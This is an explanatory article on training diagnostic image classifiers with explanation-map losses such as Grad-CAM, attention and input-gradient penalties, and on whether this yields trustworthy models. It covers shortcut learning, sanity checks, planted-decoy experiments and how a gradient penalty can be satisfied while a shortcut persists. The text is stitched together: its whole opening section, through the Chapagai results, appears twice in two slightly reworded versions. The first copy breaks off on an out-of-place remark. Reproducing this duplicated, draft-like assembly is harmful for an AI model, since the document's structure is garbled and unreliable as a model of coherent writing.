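# Does training a diagnostic model's attention maps make it trustworthy?

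## What explanation maps are and how they become training targets

A diagnostic image model is a neural network that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for each disease on its list. Training on labelled images adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores agree with the labels. This procedure doesn't record why one image scores high and another low. An explanation map is an attempt to show this with a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction. Most explanation maps are post-hoc, meaning that software computes them after training and they don't affect what the model learned.

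Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used explanation maps in training. Doctors mark the region that matters in each image, and training penalises the model both for wrong labels and for maps that stray from the marked region. Researchers hope the model will learn to get the right answer from the right part of the image. This is a reasonable hope, but whether the resulting model is trustworthy depends on what a map can show and what people mean by "trustworthy".

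### Shortcuts

The underlying worry is that a model will learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. The best-known medical case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups built detectors by combining X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this type. Their positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from various websites, while their negative images came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources separated the classes perfectly. The model did very well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of its predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region.

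Heat maps for this model sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped those letters between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only a handful of 1,000 random patch swaps of the same size had as large an effect. The test used only one pair of images, but it is much better evidence that the model relies on the letters than the heat map that prompted it.

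*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning occurs beyond COVID-19 and across model designs, and that more data does not necessarily fix it. Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset. Blur affects the whole X-ray, including the lungs, so a heat map could highlight the lungs even if the model relied only on blur.

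### Three kinds of map

The simplest map is the input gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's score and x is the image. It measures, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. For a model with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of tiny changes. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, notes that it can be too small to be informative for images far from the model's decision boundary. If a model is already 99.9% sure, slightly changing any one pixel barely affects the probability, whichever features the model relies on.

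Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the heat for a class from the last of these grids:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of pattern k at grid cell (i, j), and y is the score for the class. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) measures how much the score would rise if pattern k were slightly stronger at that cell. Averaging the gradient over all Z cells gives αₖ, the pattern's importance to the class. The second line multiplies each pattern's strength by its importance, adds up the results, and uses ReLU to set negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is a grid of perhaps 10 × 10 or 14 × 14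 cells, which software stretches over the image.

Some networks compute a class score by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) points out that in these networks, the heat before ReLU adds up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the grid, so it cannot serve as an independent check on the score.

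Attention maps belong to a different family of networks, the vision transformers. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, describe the usual recipe. The model cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches and adds one extra element, the class token, from which it finally makes its prediction. In every layer the class token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the patches, and the weights in the last layer, laid back over the image, form the attention map. These weights are part of the computation that produces the prediction, which is their great appeal. But Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, caution that they give only a partial view of how information flows through the network, and they are not specific to a class: "benign" and "malignant" get the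 same map. (Papers often use "attention" loosely for any heat map, Grad-CAM included.)

It isn't settled which kind of map is best. Chung and colleagues had medical experts draw boxes on 50 diseased images from each of four datasets, and attention maps generally matched the boxes better than Grad-CAM maps did. On breast MRI, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box in 0 to 12% of cases, depending on how the model had started its training, compared with 18 to 52% for attention. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM gave more precise maps than a gradient-weighted form of attention on blood cell and breast ultrasound images.

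### How far post-hoc maps can mislead

At a minimum, an explanation map should depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer downwards, and recomputed the map. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from properly trained networks. Plain input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of weights had been randomized.

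*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that these verdicts depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on purpose-built images that contained several objects, so a failure is not quite final. A pass shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, which is little indication of whether it highlights the evidence in the image.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven post-hoc methods with radiologists on ten findings. One group of radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined it again to show how well humans do the same task. The study scored both the methods and the second group on IoU, which is the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area, from 0 to 1, and on hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the single hottest point falls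 inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average it was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists on IoU and 29.4% worse on hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions, which are often small, though Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on IoU for consolidation and atelectasis. Saporta and colleagues concede that a map that misses the lesion could mean either that the map is a poor account of a good model or that the map is accurate and the model used something else.

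Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a plausible map means that the finding is correct. They trained two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For every finding that a model flagged, they measured how concentrated the map's heat was on the patient's chest. They then calculated an AUC, which here is the probability that a random correct flag scores higher than a random false alarm, with 0.5 as chance. For the convolutional model, heat concentration had an AUC of 0.484 at NIH, no better than chance, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence had AUCs of 0.646 and 0.685. Adding heat concentration to the confidence score never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, and it lowered the AUC in Hanoi because more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at NIH but went with fewer in Hanoi.

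They attribute confident false alarms to patterns that resemble disease and, like real disease, lie in the chest. I think most readers will find this explanation convincing.

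## What explanation maps are and how they become training targets

A diagnostic image model is a neural network that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for each disease on its list. Training on labelled images adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with the labels, but it does not record why one image scores high and another low. An explanation map is a heat map over the image, intended to fill this gap by showing which regions influenced the prediction. Most such maps are post-hoc, meaning that software computes them after training and they do not affect what the model learned.

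Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used explanation maps in training. Doctors mark the region that matters in each image, and training penalises the model for wrong labels and for maps that stray from the marked region. Researchers hope the model will learn to get the right answer from the right part of the image. This is a reasonable hope, but whether the training makes the model trustworthy depends on what a map can show and what people mean by "trustworthy".

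### Shortcuts

The underlying worry is that a model will learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not evidence of the disease. The best-known medical case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups built detectors by pooling X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a detector of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took positive images from figures in scientific papers and various websites, and negative images from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources separated the classes perfectly. The model did very well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of its predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region.

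Heat maps for this model sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped those letters between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Only a handful of 1,000 random patch swaps of the same size raised them as much. The test used only one pair of images, but it is much better evidence that the model relied on the letters than the heat map that prompted it.

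*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning also occurs outside COVID-19 and across model designs, and that more data does not necessarily fix it. Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset of COVID-19 X-rays. A blurred X-ray is blurred everywhere, including the lungs, so a heat map could highlight only the lungs even if the model relied entirely on blur.

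### Three kinds of map

The simplest map is the input gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's score and x is the image. It measures, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. For a toy model with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes the effect of tiny changes only. Ross (2018) notes in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that it can be too small to be informative for images far from the model's decision boundary. If a model is already 99.9% sure, slightly changing any single pixel barely moves the probability, whichever features the model relies on.

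Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the heat for a class from the last of these stacks:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of pattern k at grid cell (i, j), and y is the score for the class. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) measures how much the score would rise if pattern k were slightly stronger at that cell. Averaging it over all Z cells gives αₖ, the pattern's importance to the class. The second line multiplies each pattern's strength at a cell by its importance, adds up the results, and uses ReLU to set negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is a grid of perhaps 10 × 10 or 14 × 14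 cells, which software stretches over the image.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) points out that in networks that average each feature map and take a weighted sum of the averages, the heat before ReLU adds up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The map is then the score spread out over the grid, so it cannot serve as an independent check on the score.

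Attention maps belong to a different family of networks, the vision transformers. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, describe the usual recipe. The model cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches and adds one extra element, the class token, from which it finally makes its prediction. In every layer the class token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the patches, and the weights in the last layer, laid back over the image, form the attention map. These weights are part of the computation that produces the prediction, which is their great appeal. But Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, caution that they give only a partial view of how information flows through the network, and they are not specific to a class: "benign" and "malignant" get the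 same map. (Papers often use "attention" loosely for any heat map, Grad-CAM included.)

Nobody has settled which kind of map is best. Chung and colleagues had medical experts draw boxes on 50 diseased images from each of four datasets, and attention maps generally located the boxed areas better than Grad-CAM did. On breast MRI, the hottest point of the map fell inside the box in 18 to 52% of cases for attention and 0 to 12% for Grad-CAM, depending on the model's starting weights. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with a gradient-weighted form of attention on blood cell and breast ultrasound images and found that Grad-CAM gave more precise maps.

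### How far post-hoc maps can mislead

An explanation map should at least depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer downwards, and recomputed the map. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. Maps from plain input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation is a popular variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of weights had been randomized.

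*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that these verdicts depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, so a failure is not quite conclusive. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, not that it highlights the relevant evidence in the image.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven post-hoc methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. One group of radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined it again as a human benchmark. The study used two scores. IoU is the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area, from 0 to 1. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the hottest point falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but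 on average it was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists on IoU and 29.4% worse on hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on IoU for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis. Saporta and colleagues concede that it is ambiguous what a miss means, because the map may misrepresent a good model, or it may accurately show that the model used something other than the lesion.

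Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a plausible map means that the finding is correct. They trained two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For every finding that a model flagged, they measured how concentrated the heat was on the patient's chest. They then computed an AUC, here the probability that a random correct flag scores above a random false alarm, rather than the usual diseased case above a healthy one. Chance is 0.5. For the convolutional model, heat concentration had an AUC of 0.484 at NIH, no better than chance, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence reached 0.646 and 0.685. Adding the map to a confidence-based error detector never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding the map lowered the AUC, because more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at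 NIH but went with fewer in Hanoi.

Their explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from a pattern that resembles disease, and that this pattern lies in the chest, as real disease does. The measure was blunt because it counted heat on the wrong lung as plausible, and a finer one might do better. But whether the heat falls within the chest is roughly what a hurried reader can check at a glance.

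### From map to training target

All three maps come out of formulas that the training procedure can differentiate. It can therefore work out how a small change in each weight would alter the map, and adjust the weights until the map has the desired shape. The general objective, which Zhang, Gu and colleagues, in *MAGI*, and many others write in slightly different notation, is

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

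The classification loss is large when the model predicts the wrong labels, and the explanation loss is large when the map differs from the annotation mask, the region that a human marked as relevant with a box, an outline or a record of their gaze. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two losses. An early example of this scheme is a 2017 penalty on input gradients, and later work applies the scheme to vision-language models, which handle text as well as images.

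A 3 × 3 map is small enough to score by hand. Suppose that a doctor's box covers the four cells at the lower right, in bold:

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| middle | 1 | **4** | **2** |
| bottom | 0 | **1** | **1** |

The heat adds up to 10, and 8 of it lies inside the box, so the share inside is 0.8. Evenly spread heat would have scored 4/9, or 0.44, because the box covers 4 of the 9 cells. Dividing 0.8 by 4/9 gives 1.8, which is the concentration measure Chapagai and colleagues used, except that they measured heat inside the chest rather than a box. The hottest cell is inside the box, so the map also counts as a hit. IoU requires a threshold. If only cells of 2 or more count as hot, two cells remain, both inside the box. The overlap is then 2 cells and the combined area is 4, so the same map that fully succeeds as a hit gets a middling IoU of 0.5.

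A natural explanation loss for this map is the share of heat outside the box, 0.2. Suppose the classification loss is 0.30, and that training could move all the heat into the box only by raising the classification loss to 0.40. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.32 before the change and 0.40 after it, so training leaves the map unchanged. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.50 and 0.40, so training accepts a worse fit to the labels to move the heat into the box. The two totals are equal at λ = 0.5. The method has most to offer when there is no such trade-off. If a lesion and a hospital marker predict the training labels equally well, the classification loss is the same for both, and even a small λ can tip training towards the lesion.

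Ross recommends a weight that brings the two terms to a similar size. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work that gives the same advice but accepts a difference of about a factor of ten, and reports that one of its own explanation losses was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. The same λ can therefore have a strong effect in one experiment and almost none in another. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) found that accepting a lower classification score allowed the heat to be placed even better. *CAMAL* (2026) concluded that supervising attention mainly improves the attention, with smaller gains on the task.

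The mask also causes problems. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) projects each box onto the Grad-CAM grid and marks a cell 1 if it lies inside any box for that disease and 0 otherwise. Since lesions are not rectangular, the paper warns that a loss requiring heat throughout the box would teach the model to spread its evidence over healthy tissue. Masks also vary between doctors. Zhang and colleagues show annotators outlining the same lung nodule more and less generously, so a model can match one expert's mask perfectly and miss part of another's.

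Training on explanation maps relies on an assumption stated by Ross, that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then constraining them should change what it does. If the explanations are not faithful, training may make the maps look better without changing the model's behaviour.

### Four claims inside "trustworthy"

A developer who calls a map-trained model trustworthy may be claiming any of four things. The easiest to establish is alignment, meaning that the map agrees with the annotation mask on images outside the training set. This requires only a set of annotated images and a score like those above.

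Reliance is how far the prediction changes when someone changes the content of a region. A heat map cannot establish it; someone has to edit the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. Poolpol and colleagues note that heat may cover a lesion even though altering the lesion barely changes the prediction. The result also depends on how the images are edited. In their breast MRI experiment, they removed image patches in order of heat and tracked the model's confidence, so a lower area under the confidence curve meant a better map. When they blacked the patches out, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, nearly the same as the 0.355 for a random order. When they instead hid the patches from the transformer's attention computation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. Black squares don't resemble anything in a real scan, so they probably disrupt the model's predictions wherever they fall.

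Performance under distribution shift is how well a model does on data that differ from its training data, such as X-rays from another hospital. It has to be tested on such data, and a model with good reliance can still do badly. At Stanford, the convolutional model of Chapagai and colleagues still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.83. But at the alarm threshold carried over from NIH, it caught only 0.8% of them, down from 42.4% at NIH. A better map would not have fixed the threshold. A model can also do well on new data while relying on a shortcut, if the shortcut is present there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between COVID-19 and other images in both of their datasets, so a model could exploit it in either.

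Showing that a map helps clinicians make better decisions requires a study in which they judge cases with and without it, including cases where the model is wrong. The study must measure the quality of their decisions, not how much they like the map.

### When the measure becomes the target

In an ordinary model, a map that highlights the lesion is some evidence that the model relies on the lesion, because a model that uses a shortcut is less likely to produce such a map. Training on the map weakens this evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of ordinary models that use the lesion have well-aligned maps, as do 20% of those that use a shortcut. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a well-aligned map should then be 80% confident that the model uses the lesion. If training with an explanation loss raises those figures to 95% and 80%, the same map justifies only 54% confidence.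 The training may well have shifted some models from the shortcut to the lesion, which would raise the starting odds, but the map is no longer strong evidence that it did.

A model could still rely on a shortcut even when its map highlights the right region. Each cell of a late feature map draws on a wide area of the image, so earlier layers can carry information about a corner marker into a cell over the lungs, and Grad-CAM will then highlight the lungs. A transformer can mix marker information into the lesion patches before the last layer, whose attention then falls on the lesion. An input gradient can be close to zero at the marker because tiny changes there have no effect, even though replacing the whole marker flips the diagnosis. How often training produces such models is an empirical question. Scoring the map on fresh images does not rule them out, because it only guards against memorised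 masks.

Which loss works best depends on the alignment score. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, a loss that rewards the share of heat inside the object's box gave the highest share, while a loss that matches the map to the box cell by cell gave the highest IoU.

In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier together with a discriminator, a second network that learned to tell the classifier's heat maps from real lung masks. They updated the classifier's weights to make its maps pass for masks. Their stated aim was to reduce "framing sensitivity", the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings change and the evidence does not, which concerns what the classifier relies on. Yet they measure framing sensitivity by the amount of heat outside the lung mask, which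 is nearly what the discriminator had trained the classifier to reduce. They also count how often the diagnosis flips when the image is rotated. This is better evidence, because the explanation loss does not directly reward stable diagnoses. A simpler test that follows their definition would be to keep the lungs, change what surrounds them, and count the diagnoses that change.

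## Penalising input gradients on data with a planted shortcut

It is easiest to test whether a model relies on a shortcut when the experimenters planted the shortcut themselves. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained small neural networks on data containing a feature that gave away the label, and used an explanation loss to penalise reliance on it. They then scrambled or removed the feature in the test data. Later researchers applied the same loss to hospital X-rays, and similar penalties to photographs of skin.

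### The loss

The loss has three terms, which training adds together:

cross-entropy = − Σₙ Σₖ y(n, k) · log p(n, k)

gradient penalty = λ₁ · Σₙ Σᵢ [ A(n, i) · ∂/∂x(n, i) Σₖ log p(n, k) ]²

weight decay = λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

The cross-entropy is the classification loss. For example n, y(n, k) is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p(n, k) is the predicted probability of class k. The loss for each example is therefore minus the log of the probability the model gave to the correct class. It is 0.01 for a probability of 99% and 2.3 for a probability of 10%.

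In the gradient penalty, x(n, i) is one input, such as a pixel, and A(n, i) is 1 if an annotator marked that input as irrelevant. This mask covers what the model should ignore, the reverse of a doctor's box around a lesion. The penalty sums the squared input gradients at all marked positions. Weight decay, a standard small penalty on large weights θ, limits how abruptly the output can change.

Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients in irrelevant places because they couldn't say how large the gradients in relevant places should be. They used the gradient of log probabilities because this worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why. If ℓ is the log odds, the derivative of the two summed log probabilities with respect to ℓ is −tanh(ℓ/2), which is close to 1 in size when the model is confident. The penalty therefore still constrains the model on confident predictions, where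 the gradient of the probability itself would be close to zero.

They also considered altering or deleting the irrelevant inputs during training. They decided against altering them because that requires rules for sensible alterations in each domain, and against deleting them because human masks can be imprecise.

The usual way to choose a setting such as λ₁ is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. That fails here if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, since the most accurate model may be the one that exploits it. So they balanced the two main terms instead, usually with λ₁ at 1,000. When they set λ₁ far too high, the network did no better than guessing.

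### Toy colours and decoy digits

The first dataset consisted of 5 × 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and the three pixels at the top middle all differed. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image correctly, and without a penalty the network always learned the corner rule. When Ross and colleagues penalised gradients in the corners, it learned the top-middle rule instead. This switch required masks on about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, or on only 50 if every training batch included them. The network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of intermediate settings, so a penalty can leave a shortcut partly in use.

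Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. The network needed fewer than 100 training images to reach 95% accuracy when everything except the corners was penalised, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalising the corners had the opposite effect on small datasets, probably because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

The best-known experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network scored 96% on ordinary test digits. Ross and colleagues then put a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. When a mask marked the squares and training penalised the gradients there, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. Because the test changed the shortcut itself,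 this result is evidence about what the network relied on, not just about its maps.

A third dataset joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that each species was always paired with the same diagnosis. The network was 92% accurate with the flower measurements and 81% accurate once they were removed from the test data. After training with a penalty on the flower features, it was almost equally accurate with and without them.

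Other groups have repeated the decoy result. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) used digits, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) used digits and small pictures of clothing. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Experiment | No decoy | Decoy, no penalty | Decoy, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, digits | 96 | 55 | about 96 |
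| *Interpretations are useful*, digits | – | 60.1 | 99.0 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, digits | 98.8 | 78.9 | 98.8 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, clothing | 89.1 | 58.3 | 89.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the masks had to be correct. Correct masks raised accuracy on the decoy digits by 19.9 percentage points and incomplete ones by 19.6, but arbitrary masks raised it by only 3.3. On the clothing images, the gains were 31.1, 24.2 and 1.4 points. The benefit therefore came mostly from where the masks were rather than from penalising gradients in general.

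On the digits, the penalty cut the input-gradient map's score for activity on the decoy from 23.1% to 0.0%, but the Grad-CAM score only fell from 38.7% to 13.3%. Since accuracy had recovered completely, either Grad-CAM exaggerated the remaining response to the decoy or the network still responded to it in ways that rarely changed its answer.

### Finding another explanation

All of this requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure they called "find-another-explanation":

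1. Train a model without any mask.
2. For each training example, mark the inputs whose gradients are at least some fraction of the largest one. They often used 0.67.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add the new model's most influential inputs to the mask and repeat, until accuracy drops or the maps stop changing.

This produces a series of models that get similar accuracy in different ways, and an expert can choose among them. On the toy colours, the first model used the corners, the second used the top-middle pixels, and the third had noisy maps and low accuracy because no other rule was left. On the decoy digits, the second model recovered the ordinary accuracy although no one had marked the squares, but some later models used the squares again. On a text dataset of newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from round to round.

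The procedure fails if the first model relies on all the useful inputs at once. In Ross's two-input example, one class has positive values on both inputs and the other has negative values on both. Either input alone could separate the classes, but a network tends to draw a diagonal boundary that depends on both. The mask then covers both inputs, and the next model has nothing different to learn. Ross solved this by training two models together and penalising the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. This produced one model for each input. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) confirmed on further synthetic data that ordinary training blends the available rules, while joint training recovers them separately.

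*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) shows that perpendicular gradients guarantee independence between two models' outputs only under vanishingly small random changes to the input. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) adds that the guarantee fails when the underlying causes are not separate inputs, as is normal in an X-ray, where disease and blur can affect the same pixels.

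### Why a planted shortcut is a favourable test

The grey square was easy to deal with because the experimenters knew all about it. They could mask it exactly in every image and randomise it to test whether the penalty had worked. A hospital that trains a model on its own archive may not know that a shortcut exists, let alone have test images without it.

The square also sat apart from the digit, so a network could ignore it without losing any evidence. *Interpretations are useful* compared this with a version of MNIST in which each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in testing, so colour and shape occupied the same pixels. Accuracy was 0.2% both with and without the gradient penalty, while random guessing would have scored 10%. A method that penalised the contribution of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape, reached 31.0%. Image sharpness in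 an X-ray is more like the digits' colour than the grey square.

Finally, a network that ignored the square could still get 96% of the answers right from the digits alone, so giving up the shortcut raised the classification loss very little. If the network had to rely on a faint sign of disease instead of clear digits, the loss would rise much more. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that their decoy rules were not simple and that the real ones were not complex.

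Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, made models more likely to rely on the shortcut. They placed each digit beside a decoy of the same size whose colour indicated the label, and randomly swapped their sides. With ordinary training, the model scored 15.1% when the decoy's colour indicated the wrong digit. The gradient penalty raised this to 72.5%, which is a large improvement but does not solve the problem.

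*Right for the Wrong Reasons* placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a background correlated with the label, and a colour cast over the whole image. Losses that acted on the gradient map increased the garment's share of the map by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the shortcut randomised rose by at most 1.6 points. These averages include weak shortcuts, which left little to correct. However, the experimenters chose λ using accuracy on the randomised images, which a hospital with an unknown shortcut could not do.

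### How a model can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

An invented model with two inputs shows how a map can improve without the behaviour improving. Let s be the true sign of a disease and z a shortcut, each either +1 or −1, and let the model's log odds of disease be

logit = s + 4 · tanh(10z)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The factor of 10 confines nearly all of the rise to between z = −0.3 and z = 0.3, and the curve is almost flat elsewhere. In the training data s and z always agree, so only the first and last rows of this table occur there.

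| True sign s | Shortcut z | Logit | Predicted probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 99.3% |
| +1 | −1 | −3 | 4.7% |
| −1 | +1 | 3 | 95.3% |
| −1 | −1 | −5 | 0.7% |

At every training point, the gradient of the logit is 1 on s and 40/cosh²(10), or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, on z. An input-gradient map would therefore highlight almost only the true sign. Even with λ₁ = 1,000, the gradient penalty on z is about 10⁻¹⁰ per patient, against a classification loss of 0.007. Yet flipping z moves the logit from 5 to −3, and the shortcut determines the diagnosis in all four rows.

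The penalty misses this because it only measures slopes at the training points, and the steep part of the curve lies between them. A gradient measures local sensitivity, not the effect of removing or replacing a feature. This problem, known as saturation, was familiar by 2017, when *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrated it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. The gradient at the top is zero even though the input caused the whole rise. Ross and colleagues listed saturation among their method's limitations, along with the difficulty of specifying masks when single inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing by themselves.

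Training can produce a milder version of such a model, as Heo and colleagues found in a small network with two inputs. The gradient penalty made the decision boundary insensitive to the shortcut at each training point, but the boundary curved between those points, so larger changes to the shortcut could still alter the prediction. They also proved, for a simplified class of models, that zero gradients at the training points guarantee little unless something forces the whole function to be smooth.

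Weight decay can supply that smoothness. If it reduced the 10 in the invented model to 1, the gradient on z would be 1.68, which the penalty could then reduce. But smoothing also weakens the response to real evidence. On Heo and colleagues' harder decoy task, the penalised network's gradients were tiny on the decoy half of the image, but still about a quarter as large as those on the digit half. The penalty had probably worked partly by shrinking the gradients across the whole image. Ross observed a related failure when the penalty was much larger than the classification loss. Training began to move towards places, usually near the edge of the data, where it could set the gradients to zero.

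All of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive, but researchers have also deliberately altered models to change their explanation maps while barely changing their predictions.

### Remedies that change the input

One response is to measure the slope over a longer distance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the distance. For the invented model, a path from z = −1 to z = +1 gives 8, exactly the change in the logit. But the result depends on the reference, and a path that starts at z = 0.5 stays on the flat part of the curve and gives about 0.0004. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes the same weakness in networks with flat regions.

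Heo and colleagues instead altered the masked region during training and required the model to keep giving the right answer, an approach close to the one Ross and colleagues had decided against. In the invented model, flipping z while keeping the label raises the classification loss from 0.007 to 3.05, so training now penalises use of the shortcut. The alteration has to be large enough, since moving z from 1 to 0.9 would not reveal the shortcut. Searching for the most damaging alteration is also difficult when the masked region contains hundreds of pixels. On the harder decoy task, Heo and colleagues' two strongest versions of this approach scored about 68%, slightly below the gradient penalty's 72.5%. Combining either one with the gradient penalty gave 96.9%.

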